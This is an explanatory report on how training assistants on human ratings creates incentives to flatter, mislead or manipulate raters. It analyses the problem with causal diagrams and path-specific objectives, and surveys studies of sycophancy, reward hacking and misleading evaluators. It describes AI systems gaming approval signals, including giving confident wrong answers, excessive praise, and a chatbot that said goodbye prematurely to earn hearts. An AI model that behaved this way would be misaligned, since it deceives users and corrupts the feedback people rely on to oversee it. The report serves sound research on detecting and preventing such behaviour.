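# User approval as training target and channel of manipulation in AI assistants

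## How assistants learn from approval, and how to draw the problem as a causal graph

AI chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI are language models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train them on large collections of writing, and then on signals about which answers people like. The usual method for this later stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the assistant produces answers, people rate them, and training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. People read an answer before they rate it, and reading it may change what they believe or how they feel. An assistant can therefore earn approval by flattering or misleading people as well as by helping them. This problem became widely known in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users.

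A single exchange contains all the parts of the problem. Suppose a user describes a savings plan that ignores inflation and asks whether it will pay for retirement at sixty. The assistant replies, the user reads the reply and clicks a thumbs-up button, and the company stores the question, the reply and the click. Later, the company uses that click, along with many others, to train the next version of the assistant.

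### The training loop

Researchers call the assistant under training a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible answer to a question. The rater, who judges the answers, may be the user who asked or an annotator paid by the developer. Lambert's (2026) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes three basic steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and use them to train a second model, the reward model, to predict how a rater would judge a new answer. Finally, they adjust the policy so that its answers score well with the reward model. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training method ChatGPT largely inherited, the reward model was trained on comparisons of answers to about 33,000 prompts, and the final step used 31,000 prompts.

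Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired choices. An annotator sees two answers to the same question and picks one. The formula assumes that each answer has a hidden score *r*, and that the choice is a noisy reflection of the two scores:

P(answer 1 beats answer 2) = e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. If the scores differ by one point, the higher-scoring answer has a 73% chance, and if they differ by two points, it has an 88% chance. Adding the same constant to every score changes none of these probabilities, so a score has meaning only in comparison with others. To fit the model, developers usually take a language model, attach an output that gives a single number, and adjust the parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair, they minimise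 −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z).

The formula contains no term for the annotator's reasons. As Lambert points out, the chosen answer need not be correct; the annotator only has to judge it better than the alternative. If annotators tend to prefer the more confident of two equally accurate answers, then confidence raises *r* in the fitted model.

In the last step the policy writes answers to a set of questions, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation algorithm moves probability towards the high scorers. The standard objective is

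maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where *x* is the question, *y* the answer, π the policy and π_ref the model from which training started. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the starting model's, and β sets the price of moving. Developers pay that price because a reward model is only a stand-in for human judgement, and a policy that chases its scores too hard ends up exploiting its errors. The penalty applies to distance alone. A step towards flattery costs as much as an equally long step towards accuracy.

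Standard RLHF treats each question and answer as a complete episode. The answer does not determine the next question, and one score covers the whole answer. The causal analysis below finds an incentive to influence the rater even in this setup, which might seem to leave no room for manipulating the user over time.

### Annotators' comparisons and users' clicks

Paid annotators follow written instructions and usually compare two answers, often on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Developers commonly reduce this rating to a plain choice between the two before training. Users give feedback in passing, by clicking a thumbs-up, thumbs-down or heart on a single answer. The Bradley-Terry formula needs a pair, so single clicks require other methods. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) uses Kahneman-Tversky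 Optimization, which trains on answers labeled separately as good or bad. Developers can also train a classifier to predict the probability of a click and use that probability as the reward.

Clicks are harder to use, but developers have good reasons to want them. Williams and colleagues list three: users supply them for free, so training can continue without an annotation budget; the business needs satisfied users; and individual feedback lets an assistant adapt to individual tastes. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adds that annotators apply the developer's guidelines, and their judgements may not match the priorities of the people who use the product.

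Han and colleagues, all at Meta, tried this on the company's Meta AI chatbot. Users could press on a reply to leave a heart, which they did for about 0.1% of messages. The team preferred hearts to thumbs-up partly because hearts correlated more strongly with users returning. A rise of ten percentage points in a new user's share of hearts on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of that user still being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. The team trained a model to predict whether a reply would receive a heart, using a million examples in which hearts were oversampled to make up a tenth. When they checked it against ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its predicted scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in the live rate of hearts, so the model was very good at forecasting what users would click.

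Another Meta team relied less on clicks. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team trained AI characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Their main reward came from annotators' comparisons because they could control the quality of those comparisons, while data on user behaviour stayed noisy even after heavy filtering. They tried several user signals and kept two for selecting training examples, the predicted chance that the user would give a thumbs-up and the predicted chance that the user would continue the chat.

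Clicks are noisy, but a more serious problem for this report is that users have a stake in the answer. Someone who wrote the savings plan has more of a stake in hearing that it is sound than an annotator seeing it for the first time. Lambert mentions an open question, prompted by the researcher John Schulman, of whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the answers, given the risk of sycophancy. Williams and colleagues give more reasons why user ratings can mislead. People like to have their views confirmed. They rate at once, while the harm from bad advice may take months to appear, and they often cannot see everything the assistant did. Some of this applies to annotators too, since they also have to read an answer to rate it.

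### A graphical test for incentives

Drawing a training process as a graph helps show what it rewards. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses causal influence diagrams, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second. No chain of arrows leads back to its start. A decision node marks what the agent chooses, a utility node marks what it is trained to maximise, and all other variables are structure nodes. An arrow from a variable into a decision node means that the agent has access to that variable's value when it chooses.

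Their example is a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. The choice of posts affects clicks directly, since people click on what interests them. It also affects clicks indirectly, by changing the user's opinions. Provocative posts might make a user more emotional and so easier to predict, which could help the system get more clicks.

Everitt and colleagues make "could profit" precise with the idea of an instrumental control incentive, or control incentive for short. Take a variable X and an optimal policy. Leave the policy's decision in force everywhere else, but give X the value it would have had under some other decision *d*. If this swap changes the expected utility, and does so for every optimal policy, the agent has a control incentive on X. In symbols,

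E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U]

where U(X_d) is the utility after the swap. In the savings case one would imagine a user who reads the candid answer but is in the mood that the flattering answer would have produced. If the rating comes out differently, mood is worth controlling.

The diagram alone is enough to tell whether a control incentive is possible. Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram with a single decision admits a control incentive on X exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the decision through X to a utility node. Without such a chain, the swap cannot change the reward, because either the decision does not reach X or X does not reach utility. They also show that whenever such a chain exists, one can choose relations between the variables that produce the incentive.

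The test shows where an incentive can exist but not how strong it is, and it relies on the graph's arrows being correct. It also leaves out side effects. An agent may change X every time it acts, yet have no control incentive on X if X never affects the reward. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, add that a system may fail to act on an incentive because it lacks the data, training or capacity. They also doubt that a person's mind divides cleanly into nodes, since it is often unclear where beliefs end and preferences begin.

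### The path that ratings share with influence

For a rated answer the central chain is short:

answer → rater's state → rating → reward

The assistant's answer is the decision. The rater's state covers whatever in their mind affects the rating: their understanding of the subject, their beliefs about it, their mood, and their standards. The question and the rater's earlier views also affect that state, and the assistant receives the question before it answers. Reward depends on the rating.

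The rater's state lies between the decision and the utility, so by this test the diagram admits a control incentive on it. Ward, Everitt and colleagues reach the same conclusion in their series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*. A person must observe the system's behaviour before evaluating it, so the system can get better feedback by behaving in ways that affect the person. They expect the effect to be stronger in long interactions, but the incentive exists even in a one-step exchange.

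So far this resembles the recommender, but the recommender's diagram has two routes from posts to clicks, and only one passes through the user's opinions. A designer can hope to block that route and let the system learn from the other. Ratings have no such second route, because an answer's accuracy, clarity and relevance affect the rating only through the reader's opinion of the answer.

Let A be the answer, M the rater's state after reading it, and R the rating. M depends on A, among other things, and R depends on M and chance, so A affects R only through M. If the training process could hold M at one fixed value whatever the assistant wrote, the rating would have the same distribution for every answer. This would remove the incentive to influence the rater, but the rating would contain no information about which answer was better. Letting M vary with the answer restores both the information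 and the incentive.

Dividing M into the rater's understanding and mood, and removing only the arrow from the answer to mood, would not solve the problem, because the parts of M affect one another. The candid answer on the savings plan spoils the user's mood by making them understand that the money will run out. Praise lifts the mood, and a person in a good mood may check the arithmetic less strictly. A confident tone changes beliefs, as a sound argument does. Information and influence pass through the same nodes, and no arrow carries influence alone. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) uses the term "delicate state" for something, such as a person's beliefs, that is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence. It proposes a training objective that counts only effects along chosen causal paths.

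A reward model changes the diagram somewhat. While the policy trains against a fixed reward model, no person rates its answers, so it has no rater to influence. But the reward model learned from people who had read the answers they rated. If praise raised their ratings, the reward model will predict high ratings for praise. Everitt and colleagues similarly warn that when predicted clicks are used as a reward, the predictions must be based on the user's original opinions, not on opinions changed by earlier posts. When the developer collects new clicks for the next round of training, live raters are part of the loop again.

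### Being convinced and being swayed

The purpose of an answer is often to change the user's mind. The person with the savings plan asked in order to learn something, and a good reply leaves them with different beliefs. We therefore need to distinguish between the ways a reply can change beliefs.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, distinguishes rational persuasion from manipulation. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts and sound reasons, and succeeds only if they withstand the listener's scrutiny. Manipulation bypasses the listener's reasoning by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. Deception is the form of manipulation that deliberately causes false beliefs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers disagree about how to tell harmful manipulation from legitimate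 influence in practice.

Akbulut and colleagues require that the manipulator act deliberately, a requirement that is hard to apply to a policy in training. Carroll and colleagues treat intent as one of four dimensions of manipulation, along with incentives, covertness and harm, and they expect a significant share of the manipulative behaviour that AI systems learn to come from training incentives. A definition without intent is more useful for analysing ratings. Under this definition, manipulation means raising the rating by acting on the rater's beliefs, mood or standards in ways that do not improve the answer. A policy can do this without a plan, because training makes whatever scored well more likely.

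Sycophancy is agreeing with, praising or validating users when the facts or their interests call for correction. Earlier definitions were narrower. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) traces them from Ajeya Cotra's 2021 account of people who do whatever makes you happy in the short term to the now popular definition by Sharma and colleagues, which is giving answers that match a user's beliefs in preference to true ones. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) describes how later work extended the idea to social sycophancy, which is excessively protecting a user's self-image. It also repeats the common explanation for sycophancy, that annotators may favour agreeable replies.

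A wider definition of sycophancy is more likely to condemn ordinary kindness. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) counts a reply as sycophantic only if it meets three conditions: the user gives a cue, such as an opinion or a hope; the reply shifts towards that cue; and the shift makes the reply's reasoning less honest, for instance by distorting facts, misstating uncertainty or omitting a correction. If the user calls the savings plan solid and the assistant congratulates them without mentioning inflation, all three conditions hold, even though each sentence of the reply may be true. If the assistant is warm but mentions inflation, the third condition fails. Li and colleagues have tried the test on only 48 items, so how consistently people can apply it remains uncertain.

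*Complacent, Not Sycophantic* (2026) objects to the word "sycophantic" and would call language models complacent instead. It argues that a sycophant flatters to gain an advantage, while language models have no interests and no concept of advantage. This is a reason not to attribute motives to a model, but it does not affect a definition of sycophancy that refers only to the content of answers and what the facts required.

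The stored thumbs-up records none of these distinctions. The savings user might approve because the assistant explained inflation well, because it praised their discipline, because it gave a wrong figure very confidently, or because it left inflation out and so left them content. If the user later checked the figures, these cases could be told apart, since approval based on good evidence would survive the check. But the user clicks first, and the click doesn't show how carefully they looked at the answer.

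Measuring how much a person's beliefs change does not show whether they were manipulated, either. Akbulut and colleagues ran experiments with 10,101 participants in which a model argued for one side of a question, and recorded changes in beliefs and behaviour. They called the result "persuasive efficacy" because both honest and manipulative appeals could have contributed to it. They also found that the frequency of manipulative cues did not consistently predict how successful the influence was, so counting these cues in an answer is a poor guide to how much it influenced the reader.

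The Meta AI experiment shows the same ambiguity in data from real users. When Han and colleagues gave the predicted heart a small weight in training, users left 9.7% more hearts than with the baseline. With three times that weight, they left 28% more, but the score from a separate helpfulness model fell by 16%. The most visible change was a more cheerful tone, and the largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual company. A warmer manner may be what people want in such conversations, or it may please them while replacing something more useful, and a heart doesn't show which. It was easier to judge a change in how the assistant said goodbye. Users tend to leave hearts when a conversation ends well, and the most heavily optimised version began to say goodbye when users weren't ending the conversation. The share of its replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% in the baseline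 to 2.8%.

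## Applying a path-specific objective to a rating

The hearts that Meta's users left reflected both how useful a reply was and how pleasant it felt to read. A developer who wanted to train only on usefulness might score each reply as though the user's mood had come from a plain, ordinary reply instead. Farquhar and colleagues proposed training objectives of this kind, called path-specific objectives, for AI agents in general. They tested them in two small simulations, neither of which involved a language model or a human rater. The method works when the variable to protect is separate from the variable to learn from. With a rating, the user's mood and their judgment of usefulness are both in the user's mind, and separating them takes more knowledge of that mind than the rating provides.

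### Delicate states and the formula

A delicate state is easy to harm deliberately, and Farquhar and colleagues give several reasons why it is also hard to write a reward for. For example, people don't agree on how to rank the political beliefs that users ought to hold, and training a system to push users up such a ranking may be unethical. A reward may also be impossible to enforce, because an agent that can alter the machinery that issues its reward can also alter the penalty for doing so.

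Both problems arise with a rater's state after reading an answer. Developers would struggle to specify what every user should believe and feel, and the rater also issues the reward.

A path-specific objective leaves the reward function as it is and removes the agent's incentive to control the delicate state. This makes the agent safe only if the state is also stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens if someone presses the right spots but stays closed if they fumble with it or even use it as a mallet.

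To write the objective, let *a* be the action under evaluation, *ā* a default action chosen by the designer, and Z the delicate state. Z(ā) is the value that Z would have had if the agent had taken the default action. U(a, z) is the utility when the agent takes action *a* but the designer sets Z to *z*. The path-specific objective, averaged over chance, is

PSO(a) = U(a, Z(ā)) − U(ā, Z(ā))

The first term lets the action affect the reward by every route except those that run through Z. The second term is the same for every *a*, so the designer can drop it when ranking actions. If the agent acts many times, the calculation also requires an assumption about its later actions. Farquhar and colleagues assume that it will follow the policy it currently expects to follow. A single rated answer doesn't require this assumption because there are no later actions.

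This leaves the agent with no incentive to influence Z under the graphical test for a control incentive, because the objective cuts every path from the action to Z, including indirect paths through other variables. The agent may still change Z as a side effect, but it gets no reward for doing so.

The designer still has to estimate Z(ā), and Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to do it. For a policy baseline, the designer picks a trusted policy and simulates how Z would develop if the agent followed it. A state baseline instead uses a rule for how Z tends to change by itself. A fixed state, the simplest choice, keeps Z at its present value. Farquhar and colleagues consider the policy baseline the most principled, but it needs a good simulator. None of the three estimates may depend on anything the action affects. If the designer used the value of Z that the action actually produced,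 the result would be ordinary reward again.

A policy baseline for a rated answer would be an estimate of how the user would have felt after reading a reply from, say, an older assistant that the developer trusts. A state baseline might be based on the assumption that bad financial news lowers anyone's mood a little. A fixed state would be the user's mood just before reading.

### The ice-cream example

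Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the objective with an agent trying to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. The long way round earns a reward of 1, because the ice cream has melted by the time the agent arrives. The short way would earn 10, but a person is standing on the path beside a river, and trying the short way achieves nothing while they are there. The agent can also barge the person into the river, which earns 0 in itself but clears the path.

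An agent trained on ordinary reward pushes the person aside, takes the short route and gets a reward of 10. For the path-specific agent, the designer treats the person's position as delicate and fixes it at "on the path". The short route then gives no reward, even if the agent has pushed the person aside, so the agent takes the long route and gets 1. Farquhar and colleagues intended this lower reward, because the reward function had left out the person's welfare.

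They also gave the agent a 10% chance of acting at random at each step. Sometimes it knocks the person into the river by accident, then takes the short way because the path is open, and its average reward rises to 1.43. The objective therefore lets the agent respond to a changed world without rewarding it for causing the change. They scored the outcomes with a corrected reward, not used in training, that deducts 11 for barging. The ordinary agent scores −1, the path-specific agent 1, and the path-specific agent with random actions 0.9.

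The example is simple because the person's position and the agent's route are separate facts that an observer could record. The agent can also earn its reward by taking the long way, without involving the person, whereas an answer can earn approval only after someone has read it and formed an opinion.

### Three answers about the savings plan

An invented example with small numbers shows what happens when the objective is applied to a rating. Let *q* be the quality of an answer about the savings plan and *c* the unwarranted confidence that it creates in the reader. The reader's judgement of the answer, J, reflects both. M is the lift in mood from flattery; in the earlier causal chain M stood for the rater's whole state, but here it is mood alone. The rating R adds judgement and mood:

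J = q + 0.5c

R = J + M

Answer A explains that inflation will reduce the value of the savings. Answer B gives the same explanation and praises the user's discipline. Answer C wrongly tells the user, warmly and very confidently, that the plan will work. The default answer is a short reply from an older assistant that mentions inflation but includes no calculations.

| Answer | q | c | M | Ordinary rating | Mood set to default | Judgement and mood set to default | Unwarranted confidence and mood set to default |
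|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, candid | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| B, candid with praise | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| C, wrong and flattering | 0 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Default | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Ordinary ratings put the wrong answer first. When mood is set to its default value, praise no longer raises the rating, and A and B tie. C still ranks first, with 3 points, because its false assurance raises the rating through the reader's judgement, which the developer has not changed. An assistant trained on these scores would learn to give answer C, and users would still receive the flattery that comes with it. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) warns generally that an incentive to control one variable may lead to the same decisions as an incentive to control another, even if the agent has no incentive to control the second.

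Suppose the developer therefore treats judgement as delicate too. Every answer now scores 1, and training can learn nothing from the ratings.

Only the last column puts C below the others, and it requires the developer to set both unwarranted confidence and mood to their default values. Setting confidence alone gives A, B and C scores of 2, 3 and 2, so B's praise is rewarded again. The last column still scores A and B equally. The standard RLHF objective penalizes moving away from the starting model, so the best policy gives two equally rewarded answers in the same proportion as the starting model did. If that model already tended to flatter, this training would neither worsen nor remove the habit.

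To fill in the last column, the developer has to know *q* separately from *c*, but the rating gives only a total. A fourth answer that was excellent and full of praise, with *q* = 3, *c* = 0 and M = 2, would be rated 5, the same as C. Asking the rater to score judgement and mood separately would not help, because both answers would receive a 3 for judgement and a 2 for mood. The rater cannot report *c* either, because a reader who knew which part of their confidence was unwarranted would no longer have that part.

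The developer could measure *q* another way, for instance by having an expert check the sums. Training could then use the expert's score directly, and the user's rating would be needed only for matters the expert cannot settle, such as whether this user found the explanation clear.

### Why experiments cannot separate the paths

Even if the developer overcame that problem and could measure a reader's understanding and mood exactly, a second obstacle would remain. In *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005) worked out when experiments can reveal an effect that travels only along chosen paths. They assumed that the experimenter can set any variable in the graph to any value and repeat the experiment as often as necessary. An effect is identifiable if the results of all such experiments determine its size.

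Their example is AZT, a harsh drug given to AIDS patients. In their graph it can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics, and headaches, which patients treat with painkillers. AZT, pneumonia, antibiotics and painkillers all affect survival directly, but headaches do not. Experiments can show how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the painkillers they would have taken without it. They cannot show the same for antibiotics, because pneumonia affects survival both directly and by leading to antibiotics. The calculation would need patients who have the pneumonia that AZT causes but take the antibiotics they would have taken without AZT.

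The general rule is that an effect is not identifiable if, for some variable W between the action and the outcome, the analyst keeps a path from the action to W and a path from W to the outcome but blocks another path from W to the outcome. The effect is identifiable if no such variable exists and no hidden factor influences two of the variables at once. Avin and colleagues call W a recanting witness. *Counterfactual Graphical Models for Longitudinal Mediation Analysis with Unobserved Confounding* (2012) explains that W has this name because along one path it behaves as if the treatment had taken place, and along the other it "changes the story".

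Farquhar and colleagues cite this theorem but write that the effect is not identifiable if and only if there is *no* such node. The "no" appears to be a mistake, because the original theorem has the opposite condition, and they give an example of such a node in their own graph, which makes sense only with the original wording. Their conclusion, that experiments generally cannot identify these effects over several steps, is correct.

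In a rating, the reader's understanding is a recanting witness because it affects the rating both directly, since people approve of answers they find informative, and through mood. If the developer keeps the direct route and blocks the one through mood, the objective for the candid savings answer requires the rating of a user who understands that the money will run out but feels like someone who has read only the default answer. No experiment can produce this user, because the two answers can be shown to different people or to the same person in sequence, but nobody can read both for the first time.

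Avin and colleagues prove their theorem with a pair of small models, which translate easily into readers. Suppose readers come in three equally common types. Some can follow the default answer, some can follow a new answer, and some can follow both or neither. A reader who cannot follow an answer becomes irritated, and a reader gives a thumbs-up only if they follow the answer and are in a good mood. Here are two populations that fit this description:

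| Reader type | Population 1: follows default | Population 1: follows new | Population 2: follows default | Population 2: follows new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Second | yes | no | yes | no |
| Third | yes | no | no | no |

In both populations, two thirds of readers follow the default answer and one third follow the new one. The rates of thumbs-up are also the same in both, even if the experimenter cheers readers up by other means. The path-specific score of the new answer, with mood set to its default value, is the share of readers who follow the new answer and would have been in a good mood after the default answer. These are the readers who follow both answers, so the score is zero in population 1 and one third in population 2. If a rival answer had a score of one quarter, training should prefer the rival in population 1 and the new answer in population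 2, but the developer cannot find out by experiment which population they have.

Statisticians still face this limit. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) analyses a graph of the same shape, in which the first of two intermediate variables affects the second. Applied to ratings, its results mean that experiments could estimate how much a reader's understanding contributes to the rating overall, but not how much of that contribution passes through mood. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) gives an example from social policy, in which researchers want to know how much a programme improves people's mental health by getting them back into work. If the programme also raises people's belief in their own abilities, which affects both their mental health and their chance of finding a job, researchers can't answer the question from the data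 alone.

Analysts can make progress with extra assumptions. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) lists some common ones, including independence between certain variables in different counterfactual worlds. For the readers above, one might assume that whether someone follows the new answer is independent of whether they would have followed the default. The path-specific score would then be 1/3 × 2/3, or 2/9. But no experiment could test this assumption, and it is implausible because someone good with numbers will tend to follow both answers.

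Avin and colleagues point out that linear models also avoid the problem. The example with answers A, B and C was linear, so averages for judgement and mood would have been enough if the developer could have measured what each contributed to the rating. But if people in a good mood check the sums less carefully, real ratings are not just judgement and mood added together.

Farquhar and colleagues favour using simulation to avoid this problem. A programmer can run the same simulated reader twice with the same random numbers, changing only one variable between runs. This gives an exact score for the simulated reader, but for a human reader the score is only as good as the simulator.

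Farquhar and colleagues make an exception for effects that take a single time step. In their model, every variable depends only on the step before, so the ordinary and delicate parts of the state cannot affect each other before the reward arrives. This assumption can fail even for a single rated answer, because a reader's understanding can change their mood in the seconds between finishing the answer and rating it.

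### Choosing the default answer

The choice of default hardly matters in the linear example. If the default answer were mildly flattering, with M = 1 instead of 0, every score in the mood column would rise by one and the ranking would stay the same.

This changes once mood affects judgement. Suppose each unit of unwarranted confidence adds 0.5 to a cheerful reader's judgement but only 0.25 to a neutral reader's. The ordinary ratings are the same as before, since only C creates such confidence and it also cheers the reader up. With mood set to neutral, A and B score 2, and C, the wrong answer, scores only 1.5. With mood set to the level produced by the mildly flattering default, A and B score 3 and C scores 4. A developer who took the default from an older assistant that habitually praised users would end up training the new one to mislead them.

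The choice is harder when the developer treats beliefs as delicate. Suppose training lets the user's understanding of what the answer says vary, but holds their beliefs about savings fixed at what they were before reading. The user believed the plan was sound, so the candid answer looks mistaken to them and answer C looks right. An objective intended to prevent manipulation would then reward sycophancy, because it would score every answer by its agreement with what the user already believed.

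The developer could instead set the user's beliefs to what they would have been after an accurate default answer. The candid answer would then get the higher rating. But the developer would already need an accurate answer to the user's question, so the rating would add little information about the facts. A cautious default, such as declining to give financial advice, would leave the user's beliefs unchanged, and agreeing with the user would again get the higher rating.

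Farquhar and colleagues show that several earlier proposals, including decoupled approval and frozen reward models, are different ways of setting the default. A default estimated from old ratings has a further weakness, which the causal graph can hide. *Discovering Agents* (2022) re-examines the recommender that is rewarded for predicted clicks, which has no incentive to influence the user's opinions according to the usual diagram. If the developer fitted the predictions to people whom earlier recommendations had influenced, a change in how those people reacted would have changed the predictions, and therefore the recommender. The recommender is then adapting to how people can be influenced, although no arrow in the diagram shows it. The paper includes the work of Farquhar and colleagues among the analyses it calls into question, and concludes that graphical analysis is reliable only if the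 rules governing the other variables do not depend on one another in this way. A developer using ratings would therefore need to estimate the default from people whom the assistant had not already flattered or misled.

### Whether raters are stable

Even a perfect path-specific objective would only remove the incentive to influence raters. Raters are protected only if their state is stable, meaning that ordinary behaviour doesn't harm it. Farquhar and colleagues accept that this is a serious requirement. One example of such harm shows that a state is unstable, but they see no general way to prove that a state is stable. In their simulation of a content recommender, users' preferences kept drifting after the researchers removed the incentive to change them.

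Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people can think for themselves while others pull them in many directions. Someone reading an assistant's answer is in a weaker position, because they asked about something they did not know and often no one else is in the conversation to disagree. Farquhar and colleagues also describe how an unstable case could arise if the content a user finds most interesting happens to be the content that radicalises them. Answer C involved a similar coincidence when the developer set mood to its default value, because its score came from seeming right but it also flattered the user.

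*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) offers some evidence that raters judge answers better when training gives an assistant nothing to gain by misleading them. It compares a model trained on an imperfect reward with one trained on whether its answers were correct, using human evaluations of answers to 160 questions. Training on correctness made the answers more accurate, while human approval rose only slightly or fell. People's rate of approving wrong answers rose much less than under the imperfect reward. On programming tasks, evaluators became more confident, and their confidence matched their accuracy more closely. On question answering, the model learned to give right answers but not to explain them convincingly, so many evaluators chose "unsure".

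These results favour stability only in a limited sense. The tasks had answers that the researchers could check, and the study measured judgements of correctness, so it provides little evidence about mood or about beliefs that form over months. Training on correctness also replaced the rating with the quality it stands in for.

### Whether beliefs can be split

This assumes that a designer can divide the reader's state into a part that training may use and a part that it must leave alone, and can then compute a reward from the two. Farquhar and colleagues made this division in their recommender simulation, which stored users' preferences and their loyalty to the platform as separate numbers. They protected the preferences but let the system build up loyalty.

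Beliefs may depend on each other too much for this to work. The person with the savings plan might accept that the money will run out because they trust the assistant's arithmetic and have noticed prices rising. Accepting it may make them think less of their own prudence, which could make them warier of the next piece of advice or more grateful for this one. A designer who froze the person's trust in the assistant would also freeze most of what the person could learn from it. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to divide reality into variables, that beliefs are hard to observe, and that deciding which states are delicate is partly an ethical choice.

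The best reply comes from Ward and colleagues' comparison of path-specific objectives with impact measures, which penalise a system for changing the user's preferences. Such a penalty gives the system an incentive to keep users as they are, and it might even hinder them from developing new interests. A path-specific objective gives it no incentive to change users or to prevent them from changing. The person with the savings plan can therefore learn as much from the answer as they like. The designer only has to decide which effects on that person's mind will earn reward, without splitting the mind itself, and even a rough rule could stop rewarding the easiest forms of influence. Ward and colleagues add that if manipulation means intentional and covert influence, a system that does not try to influence the user's preferences is not manipulating the user.

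This reply is convincing about side effects but less convincing about what to reward. A designer who rewards an answer for teaching the user about inflation must still decide whether to reward the resulting disappointment or gratitude, so the coupling arises again. Defining manipulation by intent also does not address answer C, which misleads the user whatever the assistant intended.

The reply becomes stronger if the designer divides the answer into components instead of imagining a reader who has read two different answers at once. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) develops a theory of causal paths that does not refer to such readers. Under this approach, researchers divide a treatment into components that act by different routes, then run a trial in which people receive one component without the other. An editor could rewrite every answer in the tone of the default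 answer and remove the praise before collecting the rating. Answers A and B would then be the same text. Real people would be rating something they had read, so a randomised trial could measure the effect.

This fits a further result by Avin and colleagues, who prove that every identifiable path-specific effect is equivalent to one in which all the blocked arrows start at the action. Removing praise from the text blocks the direct arrow from the answer to mood but not the arrow from understanding to mood. Because the second arrow remains, experiments can measure the effect, but some of the incentive remains too. An assistant could still keep users cheerful and earn better ratings by not telling them about inflation. The designer could remove that incentive only by also blocking the arrow from understanding to mood, which would make the effect unidentifiable.

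In the numerical example, rewriting answer C without its praise lowers its rating from 5 to 3, still above the candid answer's 2. An editor could also tone down some of its confidence. But the claim that the plan will work is part of the answer's content, and an editor who corrected it would be supplying the quality that the rating was supposed to measure. The same would happen if an editor added inflation to an answer that misleads by omitting it. Splitting the answer helps with features that an editor can remove without changing the content, such as praise, cheerfulness and extra length.

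*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes a similar suggestion for reward models, which often respond to bullet points, length or a confident tone. It proposes using randomly assigned templates, which set an answer's format independently of its content, to estimate the effect of true quality on preference. But a template that changes only the format seems to measure the effect of format instead. This is useful because a developer could then subtract that effect, but the remaining score would still include raters' mistakes about the content.

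### The nearest experiments with language models

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that trains a language model on human ratings with a path-specific objective. Ward and colleagues left it to future work to measure how much such objectives reduce manipulation in practice, and suggested that researchers may first need to understand human agency better.

In the closest training experiment, which removes a different set of paths, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025, *MONA*) trained language models on two-step tasks. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an early action for everything that follows from it, so a model can learn to use the first step to make the second easier to cheat on. Under their method, the reward for each step depends only on that step and an overseer's estimate of how useful it will be later. This removes the incentive to influence later states and rewards,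 much as a path-specific objective removes the incentive to influence a delicate state. They say that the method does not solve sycophancy in individual answers, where one step is enough to please the user. Using causal analysis, they also find that the model still has an incentive to manipulate the person giving approval, for example by making a rater think that an action will turn out well.

Work on reward models comes closer to the arithmetic of the A, B and C example. *RRM* (2024) describes ODIN, a method that splits the predicted reward into one part for quality and one for length. It also discusses a version of the AlpacaEval benchmark that compares models' answers as if they were equally long. Statisticians call the result a controlled direct effect, the effect that remains when the analyst holds an intermediate variable at a chosen value. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) instead adds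 a term to reward-model training to reduce how much the predicted reward depends on spurious features.

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) tests this general approach on sycophancy as well as length. Its reward model, CausalRM, learns separate representations for features that should affect the reward and features that should not. On mathematical problems, its average predicted reward hardly changed with answer length, with a standard deviation of 0.03 across length groups. It was also much less sensitive to sycophantic cues than strong alternatives.

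These methods are far easier to apply than a path-specific objective because they control for a feature of the text rather than a state of the reader. A program can count words, and a researcher can add a sycophantic phrase to an answer and see whether the score changes. Once someone has identified such a feature, these methods can stop a reward model from rewarding it. But Answer C would still be a problem without its praise, because its remaining claim looks like good advice to the reader.

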